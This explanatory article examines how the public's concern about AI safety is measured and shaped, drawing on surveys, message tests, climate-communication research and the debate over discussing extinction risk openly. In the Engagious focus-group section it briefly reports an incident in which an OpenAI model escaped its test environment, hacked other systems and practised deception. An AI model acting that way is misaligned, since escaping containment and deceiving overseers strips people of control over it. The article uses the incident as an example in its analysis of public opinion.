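# How Non-Specialists Come to Worry About AI Safety, and What Concrete Cases Do to Their Concern

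## What public concern about AI safety is and how it is measured

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. The field covers software that fails in a hospital or on a battlefield, chatbots that could help someone build a weapon, and future systems that might pursue aims their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Some people in the field study extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity, or catastrophic risk, which also includes very large disasters short of extinction. Public concern about AI safety is the worry that people outside the field feel about any of these dangers. Researchers measure it mostly with surveys, most of them American.

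Few people outside the field of AI safety define it as specialists do. Someone who is worried about AI may be thinking of facial recognition cameras, a job that software could take over, or an electricity bill that has gone up since a data center (a large building of computers, used among other things to train and run AI models) opened nearby. Many specialists would place all of these outside AI safety. A lost job is an economic effect of a system that works as intended. A higher bill comes from the power the building uses, and it would be just as high if the computers did something else. Surveillance is a borderline case. Many treat it as a matter of privacy law, though a government that uses AI to suppress its population is misusing AI by any definition. Non-specialists have good reason to group these harms together, because the same companies and technology are behind all of them, and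 in everyday speech "safe" means safe for oneself and one's family.

People also picture different things when they think of AI. For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction and fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand social issues, has likewise found a poor grasp of what AI is. Concern about "AI" can therefore rise without anyone having thought about AI safety in the specialist's sense, and any claim that an air strike or a planned data center makes people care about AI safety has to account for this.

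### Awareness, concern, priority and understanding

Four different things go by the name of public concern, and a person can have one without the others.

Awareness means having heard of something. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" Of these, 48% answered "a lot", 48% "a little" and 3% "nothing at all". In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, only 26% had answered "a lot".

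Concern about AI means being worried by it. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

Priority means ranking AI risk above other issues. In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. From their answers, it estimated that 42% of American adults would pick nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five dangers named. This measures priority only in a narrow sense, because people judged which danger was most likely, not which one a government should deal with first.

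Understanding means knowing how AI works, so measuring it requires survey questions with a right answer. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports what Americans answered when asked what a chatbot does when someone types in a question. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 45% believed it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% believed it follows a script.

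People show more understanding of AI when asked whether it makes things up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating", the usual term for this. Many people seem to have learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes, without knowing why. Measured understanding of AI therefore depends on whether researchers test awareness of these mistakes or knowledge of their causes.

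The Pew figures also show that awareness of AI can rise without a rise in measured concern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in early 2026, but the share more concerned than excited was 52% in both the summer of 2023 and June 2026.

"Concern" about AI can mean several things. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that this question could be read as asking how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels, so it asked about these separately. Only 9% of its respondents thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Asked how much they worry in daily life about any negative effects of AI, 72% answered a little or not at all. A headline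 saying that nearly half of Americans are concerned about extinction would be accurate, but it would give a false picture of how much they worry in daily life.

### How wording and answer options change the result

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, gives the fullest account of these problems. One of its examples uses two British surveys from 2023. In an October poll, 48% of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 38% thought the reverse, which makes the country look divided. In the other survey, the figures were 28% and 14%. That survey also counted people who thought the risks and benefits were equal, and they were the largest group, at 43%. A journalist could use the second survey to report that only 28% are pessimists, or that pessimists outnumber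 optimists two to one, and both reports would leave out the most common view.

How a survey describes AI may matter as much. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities had offered more levels of good and harm to choose from. The samples also differed, and Rethink Priorities could not say which difference was responsible, so the 39-point gap does not show that public opinion changed by that amount.

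Measured concern also depends on whether people rate a danger on its own or choose it from a list. Dreksler and colleagues report two British surveys from the autumn of 2023. In one, 61% were fairly or very worried about losing control of power-seeking AI systems. In the other, people could choose up to three greatest risks out of nine, and 34% chose humans losing control of AI, behind job losses (45%) and the loss of human creativity (35%). People who rate dangers separately don't have to choose between them, so most say they are worried about most of the dangers they are asked about. A limited choice makes them compare dangers, so it comes closer to measuring their priorities.

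Reported concern also depends on who would be harmed. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% placed AI in the top two of five grades of risk for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. Respondents had first read a definition saying that some AI can work without human supervision and can replace humans in many tasks. Such a definition ensures that everyone is answering about the same thing, but it may also give people worries they did not already have.

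Answers also depend on the rest of the questionnaire. A question about crime can change the answer to a later one about safety, and people tend to stick to positions they took earlier. Some people answer without having an opinion. The polling company Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its surveys, and in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. An "I don't know" option lets people say they have no opinion, but Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of the AI survey questions in their database. They also cite a rule of thumb that around 4% of people in any poll will agree with a bizarre claim, such as that lizardmen control the world. That is about the same as the 4% who chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction in Rethink Priorities' survey.

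Wording does not always matter, though. In 2018 GovAI researchers randomly varied whether 2,000 Americans read about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" when judging whether the technology needs careful management. The survey, published in 2019, found no detectable difference between the three terms (*Appendix C*). It also found no detectable difference in whether people expected automation to create or destroy jobs when the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years ahead or gave no date. It is hard to predict which changes of wording will affect answers, and the only way to find out is to test them against each other.

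### What a poll, a repeated poll, a panel and an experiment can show

A one-off poll gives the state of opinion at one moment. For a random sample of size $n$ in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a poll of 1,000 people who split evenly, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. This covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not bias from a slanted question or from people refusing to take part. A one-off poll can show that two opinions go together, for instance that people who expect more harm from AI are keener to regulate it, but not that one causes the other.

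A repeated poll measures change by asking a new sample the same question each time. In Pew Research Center's series, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question was longer and referred to AI "computer programs", so that first figure is a little less comparable. The jump took place within about eight months, but the poll can't show what caused it, because chatbots came into wide use and prominent warnings about AI filled the news over the same period. Dreksler and colleagues complained in January 2025 that such series were rare. Germany had one of the best, a monthly survey of 1,000 people that ran from 2020 to 2024.

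In a panel study, researchers survey the same individuals more than once, so they can detect changes that cancel out in the total. If a tenth of the population became concerned and another tenth stopped being concerned, a repeated poll would show no change. A panel study would show who changed and whether, for example, a data center was planned near them. It would not establish the cause, because people near a planned data center differ from other people in many ways. Pew draws its respondents from a standing group that it calls a panel, but its published totals, like those of a repeated poll, don't show which individuals changed.

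To establish a cause, researchers use a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. Here is an invented example. A research team splits 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group reads a neutral text about AI, and the other reads about an air strike in which software picked out the target. Afterwards 52% of the first group and 58% of the second say that they are concerned about AI. Because chance alone decided who read what, the groups should be alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, apart from accidents of the draw. The question is whether such accidents could produce a difference of 6 points by themselves. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is

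$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{500} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 0.062$$

or about 6.2 points. That is larger than the margin for either group alone (about 4.4 points), because both figures are uncertain. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 12 points. So the experiment establishes no effect. It doesn't establish that the text had no effect either, and a report that "reading about the air strike made no difference" would be as wrong as one that announced a 6-point rise. With 1,000 people in each group the margin would shrink to about 4.4 points, and the same 6-point difference would count as evidence.

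*Study Report*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 experiment in which 403 American adults rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI. Half of them saw a one-sentence definition of each harm, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. Those who saw the examples were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The report concludes that the extra information made no difference. This conclusion is too strong, because a confidence interval centred on 0.14 that includes zero must also extend to at least 0.28, so a modest effect remains possible. The result is evidence against a large effect, at least in a group where three quarters already rated their knowledge of AI as moderate or better.

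Even a well-powered experiment measures only the effect of one text on people who were made to read it, usually minutes later, and only on the questions the researchers thought to ask. If people read about an air strike and then answer questions only about air strikes, the experiment can't show whether their worry extends to AI in general. The spread of concern from one case to AI as a whole, or the reverse, is called spillover. To test for spillover from a case, researchers have to give people a text about that case and then ask them about something broader.

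### What people name when asked about their worries

When GovAI's researchers ran their 2018 survey, AI was still a remote subject for most Americans. Respondents estimated how likely each of 13 problems was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years. According to *Appendix C*, surveillance and digital manipulation had the highest average estimates, at 69%. The critical failure of an AI system, which was much closer to what safety researchers then worried about, averaged 55% and was rated least important. In a separate list of 15 global risks, harm from AI tied with harm from synthetic biology as the least likely. Five years later, when Rethink Priorities ran its survey, ChatGPT was out and an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research had made the news. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but few people ranked AI first on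 any list of dangers.

The 2025 Clearer Thinking study by Travis M. gives a more detailed ranking. Concern was highest about misinformation, including deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video), followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and then job losses in fourth place. Next came concentration of power, autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack) and the gradual handing over of control to AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities in all areas and could endanger humanity, ranked 13th. The possible suffering of AI systems ranked last by a clear margin.

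Although superintelligence ranked thirteenth, average concern about it was still above "somewhat concerned". The top three concerns ranked clearly above the bottom twelve, but many neighbouring ranks in between could have been reversed in another sample. The top three were all about people misusing AI, which belongs to AI safety even on the specialist's definition. The public differs from many specialists on loss of control, which people rate as a worry but not the main one. As in the survey by Eom and colleagues, people feared more for others than for themselves, with 55% highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives.

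People who were more concerned about any one of the 16 harms tended to be more concerned about each of the others (the average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This could be spillover, in which worry about one harm feeds worry about the rest, or it could be that some people worry more than others or choose higher ratings on every question. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

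Another weakness of a fixed list is that respondents cannot choose a worry it leaves out. The study's list omitted the effects of data centers on nearby communities, which were becoming a common complaint while the study was under way. Open questions avoid this problem. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the American polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering aloud between March 23 and April 3, 2026. The opening question was "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" The largest group, 33%, was concerned but mixed. The most common worries were that AI is too little regulated, that it will take people's jobs, and that deepfakes and other false material will make it hard to know what is true. A few people remarked, unprompted, that even those who build AI do not seem to have it under control. Extinction is not among the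 common worries that Slingshot lists.

Slingshot then asked about particular cases, and the answers became more heated. After hearing that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women and more than 23,000 of children, 34% responded with outrage and disgust, while 13% had not heard of the incident before. In response to an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, and many talked about their own work and households. These reactions were strong, but Slingshot had just given respondents the alarming facts, so the results can't establish how often people think about such things.

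Respondents leaned against AI when asked "What do you think about AI being used in war?", but a plurality supported the US military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. *FOCUS POLL*, Slingshot Strategies' summary of its own poll, attributes the difference to one question being abstract and the other specific, and reports that supporters distinguished AI as an analytical tool from AI as a decision-maker. That explanation may be right, but the "abstract" question also opened with a specific story: the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. The Iran question gave the military's own account, which stressed a speed that would have been impossible without AI. It did not mention civilian deaths, although some respondents brought up the bombing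 of a girls' school themselves. Leading with a company's objection in one question and the military's success in the other might alone explain the shift. To test this, Slingshot would have had to give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same Iran case.

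## The case for starting from concrete, present harms

Slingshot's respondents gave more heated answers about particular cases than about AI in general, and some campaigners want to use such reactions to build public pressure. They advise starting with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, rather than with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this most fully in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

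Trippenbach and colleagues count themselves part of the AI safety community and want laws that would reduce the risk of extinction, but they doubt that talking about extinction will get those laws passed. They argue that governments respond to the public on issues the public ranks high, while lobbyists and officials mostly decide the rest. The public ranks AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on extinction risk that drew attention around the world, but Trippenbach and colleagues see no mass movement since then and no strong evidence of growing concern about extinction. In various polls, the share of people worried about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60%.

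The absence of a mass movement is weak evidence on its own, because news coverage of jobs and deepfakes had not produced one either. The case for starting from present harms therefore depends on the psychology behind it and on direct comparisons of messages.

### Three reasons why people might not respond to extinction

The first reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they play down or reject the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this reaction to messages as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book on AI.

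The classic experiments measured how harshly people defend their moral code after thinking about death, not whether they reject a warning. In one that Rosenblatt and colleagues published in 1989, municipal judges who had just answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, while other judges set an average of $50. People reminded of death might turn on AI companies just as easily as on the person warning them. The effect may also be less reliable than it once seemed. Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that 21 laboratories had repeated another well-known experiment of this kind and found little or no effect.

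*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides some evidence about AI itself, from a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about the same stark book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, so there was no sign of the predicted backlash. However, the survey had no comparison group, and people who avoid the thought of death probably didn't attend.

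The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year, it would grow 1,024-fold in ten years, but someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line would expect it to grow only 11-fold. Trippenbach and colleagues think this mistake makes scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic, even to educated people. If so, it weakens only warnings that depend on rapid growth, such as a forecast of mass unemployment within a few years, and not the warning that companies are building machines they may not be able to control.

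The third reason is that extinction has no connection to the hearer's own life. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* provide images of one, but they make the danger look like entertainment.

Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it too would be an unprecedented catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues report that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, affected both opinion and policy. They attribute this to viewers' familiarity with the pictures of Hiroshima and to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation is good, but it changes the advice. Catastrophe can move people if they know of a real event that resembles it,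 so a campaigner might look for such an event instead of changing the subject to jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three mechanisms from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that the mechanisms apply to AI.

### Vivid cases, single victims and dread

Older research explains more directly why a single case might have a large effect. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard lists that mixed the names of 19 famous people of one sex with the names of 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants, 80 wrongly judged the famous group to be larger.

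Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot's role. After the news coverage in August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" surged, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for years, rose with them. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, even at their peak when the 2023 statement came out, but they also rose a little in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this rise as a by-product of the suicide story, but it could equally be that people who read about one death went on to look up larger dangers. Search totals can't settle this, because they don't show who searched for what or why.

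A named victim may add to the effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants five dollars and the chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The finding is now in doubt, because Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they found no such effect. If the original finding holds, campaigners who move from one child's death to the general danger could weaken the story's appeal.

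Research on dread, however, seems to favour talking about extinction by AI. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic described two main qualities that shape how people see a hazard. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to do their damage. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Extinction by AI ought to score high on both qualities, as nuclear power did. Supporters of the present-harms view can reply that Slovic's participants were answering researchers' questions, and that people who dread a hazard when asked about it may not think about it otherwise.

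Research in the same tradition gives this view some support. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's approach to AI, describes a pattern found across many technologies, in which people tend to think a technology is safer the more useful they find it. Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot every day may therefore discount a distant danger from it, but a harm that comes from that same everyday use is harder to dismiss.

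### What the message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared messages directly. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a non-profit that uses media to encourage public action on AI), the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their research was for a campaign, and they wanted to find out which messages would get Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three months before the test, Seismic was already promoting personal concerns as the way to engage the public, so it may have wanted messages about them to do well. But a group worried about extinction had no obvious interest in finding that extinction messages fail.

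The survey ran on October 20 and 21, 2025, with 1,063 American respondents. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages drawn at random, from which the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest version, the score of a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

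With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that respondents picked as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 700 times would score 0.10.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest; did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
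| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive; did best among those aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message; about zero without it |
| Extinction | Lowest average score |

According to the paper's summary, extinction came last in every demographic group. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

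Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked above two present harms, inequality and mental health, so the ranking doesn't divide neatly into present and catastrophic dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. If so, a catastrophe can worry people as much as present harms do when they already have some picture of it, much as Trippenbach and colleagues argued about nuclear war.

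Each theme had three messages, so the wording of one could also shift the result for the whole theme. The mental health message that did so badly was a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Three different messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

The scores are also relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. Some theme has to come first and another last, whether all six would persuade nearly everyone or none would persuade anybody. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction messages are "ineffective", but the test shows only that people preferred the others.

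The test also did not measure persuasion. It did not compare people's opinions before and after reading, include a group that saw no message, or give anyone the chance to sign anything. Respondents judged which messages were compelling, and people are poor judges of which messages persuade. In a 2018 article, Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons in which researchers had both asked people which of two messages was more persuasive and measured which one was. People's judgments matched the measurements only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People may also be slow to act on jobs, the theme with the highest score. In focus groups, they cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

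The test is good evidence that Americans find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction. It is still unclear whether those messages would make anyone more worried about AI or more willing to act. Randomized studies of extinction headlines by other researchers come closer to answering this.

### The audiences the campaigners chose

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI less as a problem in itself than as one of many things that make life more pressured and less stable.

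To find audiences, Seismic asked respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 questions. It used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, the first three of which captured 49% of the variation. It then grouped people with similar positions on these scales, settling on 20 groups. Seismic picked out five of these for their concern about AI and readiness to take civic action, and the paper concentrates on two of the five.

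The Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs and more about society: 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war, and 60% think AI is regulated too little.

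The Urbanites fit the idea that people need a personal stake, but the World Guardians complicate it. They are at least as promising an audience, yet much of what concerns them happens to other people or lies in the future, and they take some interest in extinction risk when it adds to dangers they already worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues call both groups receptive to messages about everyday harms, but this is a prediction based on the groups' attitudes. The message test came four months later, with an American sample, and the paper breaks down the results by demographic group, not by these segments.

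### When the concrete case is itself about loss of control

Later campaign research suggests that "concrete" and "present harm" are not the same thing. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the American research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants reacted to messages as they heard them. In the first round, the script moved from present harms to catastrophic risk, citing warnings about the latter from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

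For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. The episode was named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people across the groups now found catastrophic risks plausible. The rounds differed in other ways too, including an admission in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, the result fits the argument about Hiroshima, since jobs and children opened the conversation but a concrete example of the same kind of danger made catastrophe believable.

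### What happened when campaigners made climate change local

Climate campaigners have tried a similar approach for much longer, so there is far more evidence about it. They drew on research into psychological distance, which is how far away something feels in time, space or likelihood, or because it happens to other people. *Climate Change From a Distance* explains that, according to construal level theory, people think about close things more concretely than distant ones. Surveys found that people who felt climate change was distant were less concerned about it. This research led to the advice to show people the floods and heat in their own area.

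Experiments have given this advice little support. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, pooled correlational and experimental studies. Across 40 correlational studies with 36,305 participants, people who felt more distant from climate change did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. Across 34 experimental studies with 57,855 participants, attempts to reduce the distance had an effect of only 0.03 on action. Squaring these figures shows that distance is associated with about 6% of the variation in climate action in the correlational studies and 0.1% in the experiments. The most likely explanation is that feeling close to the problem and acting on it often have a common cause, such as an existing interest in the environment, so changing one does little to the other.

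An earlier review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), reached a similar conclusion. It found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. Grist reported that more than 80% of the 30 studies in the review found no evidence that stressing closeness worked.

The largest single experiment gave a more mixed result. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other approach, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Participants could also earn trees for a planting project by doing a tedious task, and reducing psychological distance appeared to lower the number they earned. The psychological distance exercise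 was one of the longer ones, and some participants may have run out of patience.

Making a danger local can even reassure people. PreventionWeb's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* summarizes a 2024 study in which coastal residents became less concerned after seeing maps of projected flooding. A likely reason is that many could see their own homes would stay dry. Among other residents, who learned how flooding would disrupt traffic and commutes, perceived harm rose by 0.23 points on a four-point scale, although both groups were reading about the year 2100. A campaign about jobs could also reassure people if it leads them to conclude that AI threatens other people's work but not their own.

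### How far the climate comparison applies to AI

Supporters of the present-harms view reply that views of AI may have more room to change, because people do not yet feel that it threatens them personally. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, twice as many Americans saw a high risk for society as saw one for themselves. Supporters add that many of the climate experiments used weak methods, such as a short text about a nearby place. Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when researchers reduced several kinds of distance at once, and under the best conditions the effect on people's intentions exceeded 0.10.

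In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger method. American participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own life with help from an AI system, which drew on details they had given about themselves. In one experiment, the story described how cuts to science funding had delayed an appointment with a medical specialist. In the other, it described how a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life. Writing these stories made both dangers feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). It also raised support for policies to address them, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

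So a danger can feel much closer without a similar change in what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the topic is less polarizing, but they also used different policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the gap. In the science experiment, policy views changed mainly among people who knew little about the topic. If the pattern holds for AI, personal stories should work best on people who have not yet made up their minds. That group may be shrinking, since nearly half of Americans say they have heard a lot about AI.

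The best reply is that the climate experiments mostly tested a different strategy. They tried to make one danger feel closer, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues propose talking about a different danger. Losing a job to software differs from extinction in kind, severity and likelihood as well as in distance. The closest climate equivalent would be to campaign against coal because of asthma rather than floods. The failure of local flood maps is weak evidence about whether that would work.

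But if the harms are different, people may want different remedies for them. Even in the sea-level study, the information about commutes increased support for building flood controls but not for policies to get more people to take out flood insurance. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people need not come to worry about extinction as long as lawmakers pass laws that reduce the risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. Engagious's first round offers some support, since participants backed six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

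Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could get no further than shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots. That risk is probably greater for a campaign about jobs than for one about children. A company that has to test whether its chatbot harms teenagers could use some of the same staff and procedures to test whether it helps people build weapons. A retraining programme or a tax on automation would not create any capacity for such testing, so jobs may be the least useful theme for AI safety even though it scored highest in the message test.

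## The case for stating the catastrophic risk directly

Some campaigners tell lay audiences outright that advanced AI could kill everyone. They want people to worry about extinction because they think it is the danger that matters most and that no government will deal with it unless it sets out to. A campaign about children and chatbots might win useful safety laws without making anyone worry about extinction.

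In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known warning of this kind, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement contains no probability, no explanation of how extinction would happen and no proposal for a particular law, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about all three to sign.

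*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters also endorsed the statement, though only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Neither figure shows how high people would rank AI among other priorities, because the statement doesn't mention any that would have to receive less attention.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, goes much further than the statement. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI, because it expects smarter-than-human AI to destroy humanity otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title Trippenbach and colleagues expected to put people off.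 ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, takes a similar message to legislators.

### Saying what one believes

Part of the case for bluntness is moral. During a dispute over AI companies' voluntary safety policies, Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, and his co-author Gabe complained that many people in AI safety praised these policies in public while privately believing that development should stop. They call this lying. By their definition, people lie when they hide a belief in a way that predictably leaves others believing something false, even if everything they say is true.

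Some readers of Leahy and Gabe objected that leaving something out is not lying. One pointed out that people can campaign for smaller nuclear arsenals without adding that world peace would be better still. Another, who had talked to people working on AI policy, thought that many of them promote rules against AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about an AI takeover. Since they do believe bioweapons are a danger, this reader argued, they would be lying only if they played down takeover when asked about it. That seems right about the word "lying", but a legislator who hears only about bioweapons will still come away with a wrong idea of what the speaker fears most. Trippenbach and colleagues have at least published their reasons for campaigning on jobs and children, although a voter who sees only the resulting advertisement won't know those reasons.

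Another practical reason to be direct is that people notice evasion. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, that speakers who focus on a danger they consider secondary tend to seem slightly unnatural, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He recalls dinners at which other guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that self-improving AI worried him far more. An unnamed official's dinner remark is weak evidence, but such fears do come up elsewhere in Congress. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable that turned to existential fears, alongside worries about AI-generated pornography and chatbots handling government data.

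In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares applies the argument to SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the veto supported his advice. National politicians were discussing regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, which he took as a sign that they had not heard the warning, and he thought a bill requiring annual reports made it hard to believe that its backers feared for everyone's lives. He concedes that the evidence fitted both views. He finds better evidence in the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky,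 which five of about seven national security professionals praised strongly before it came out. However, most elected officials they approached declined to comment, and some of those who liked the book would say so only in private.

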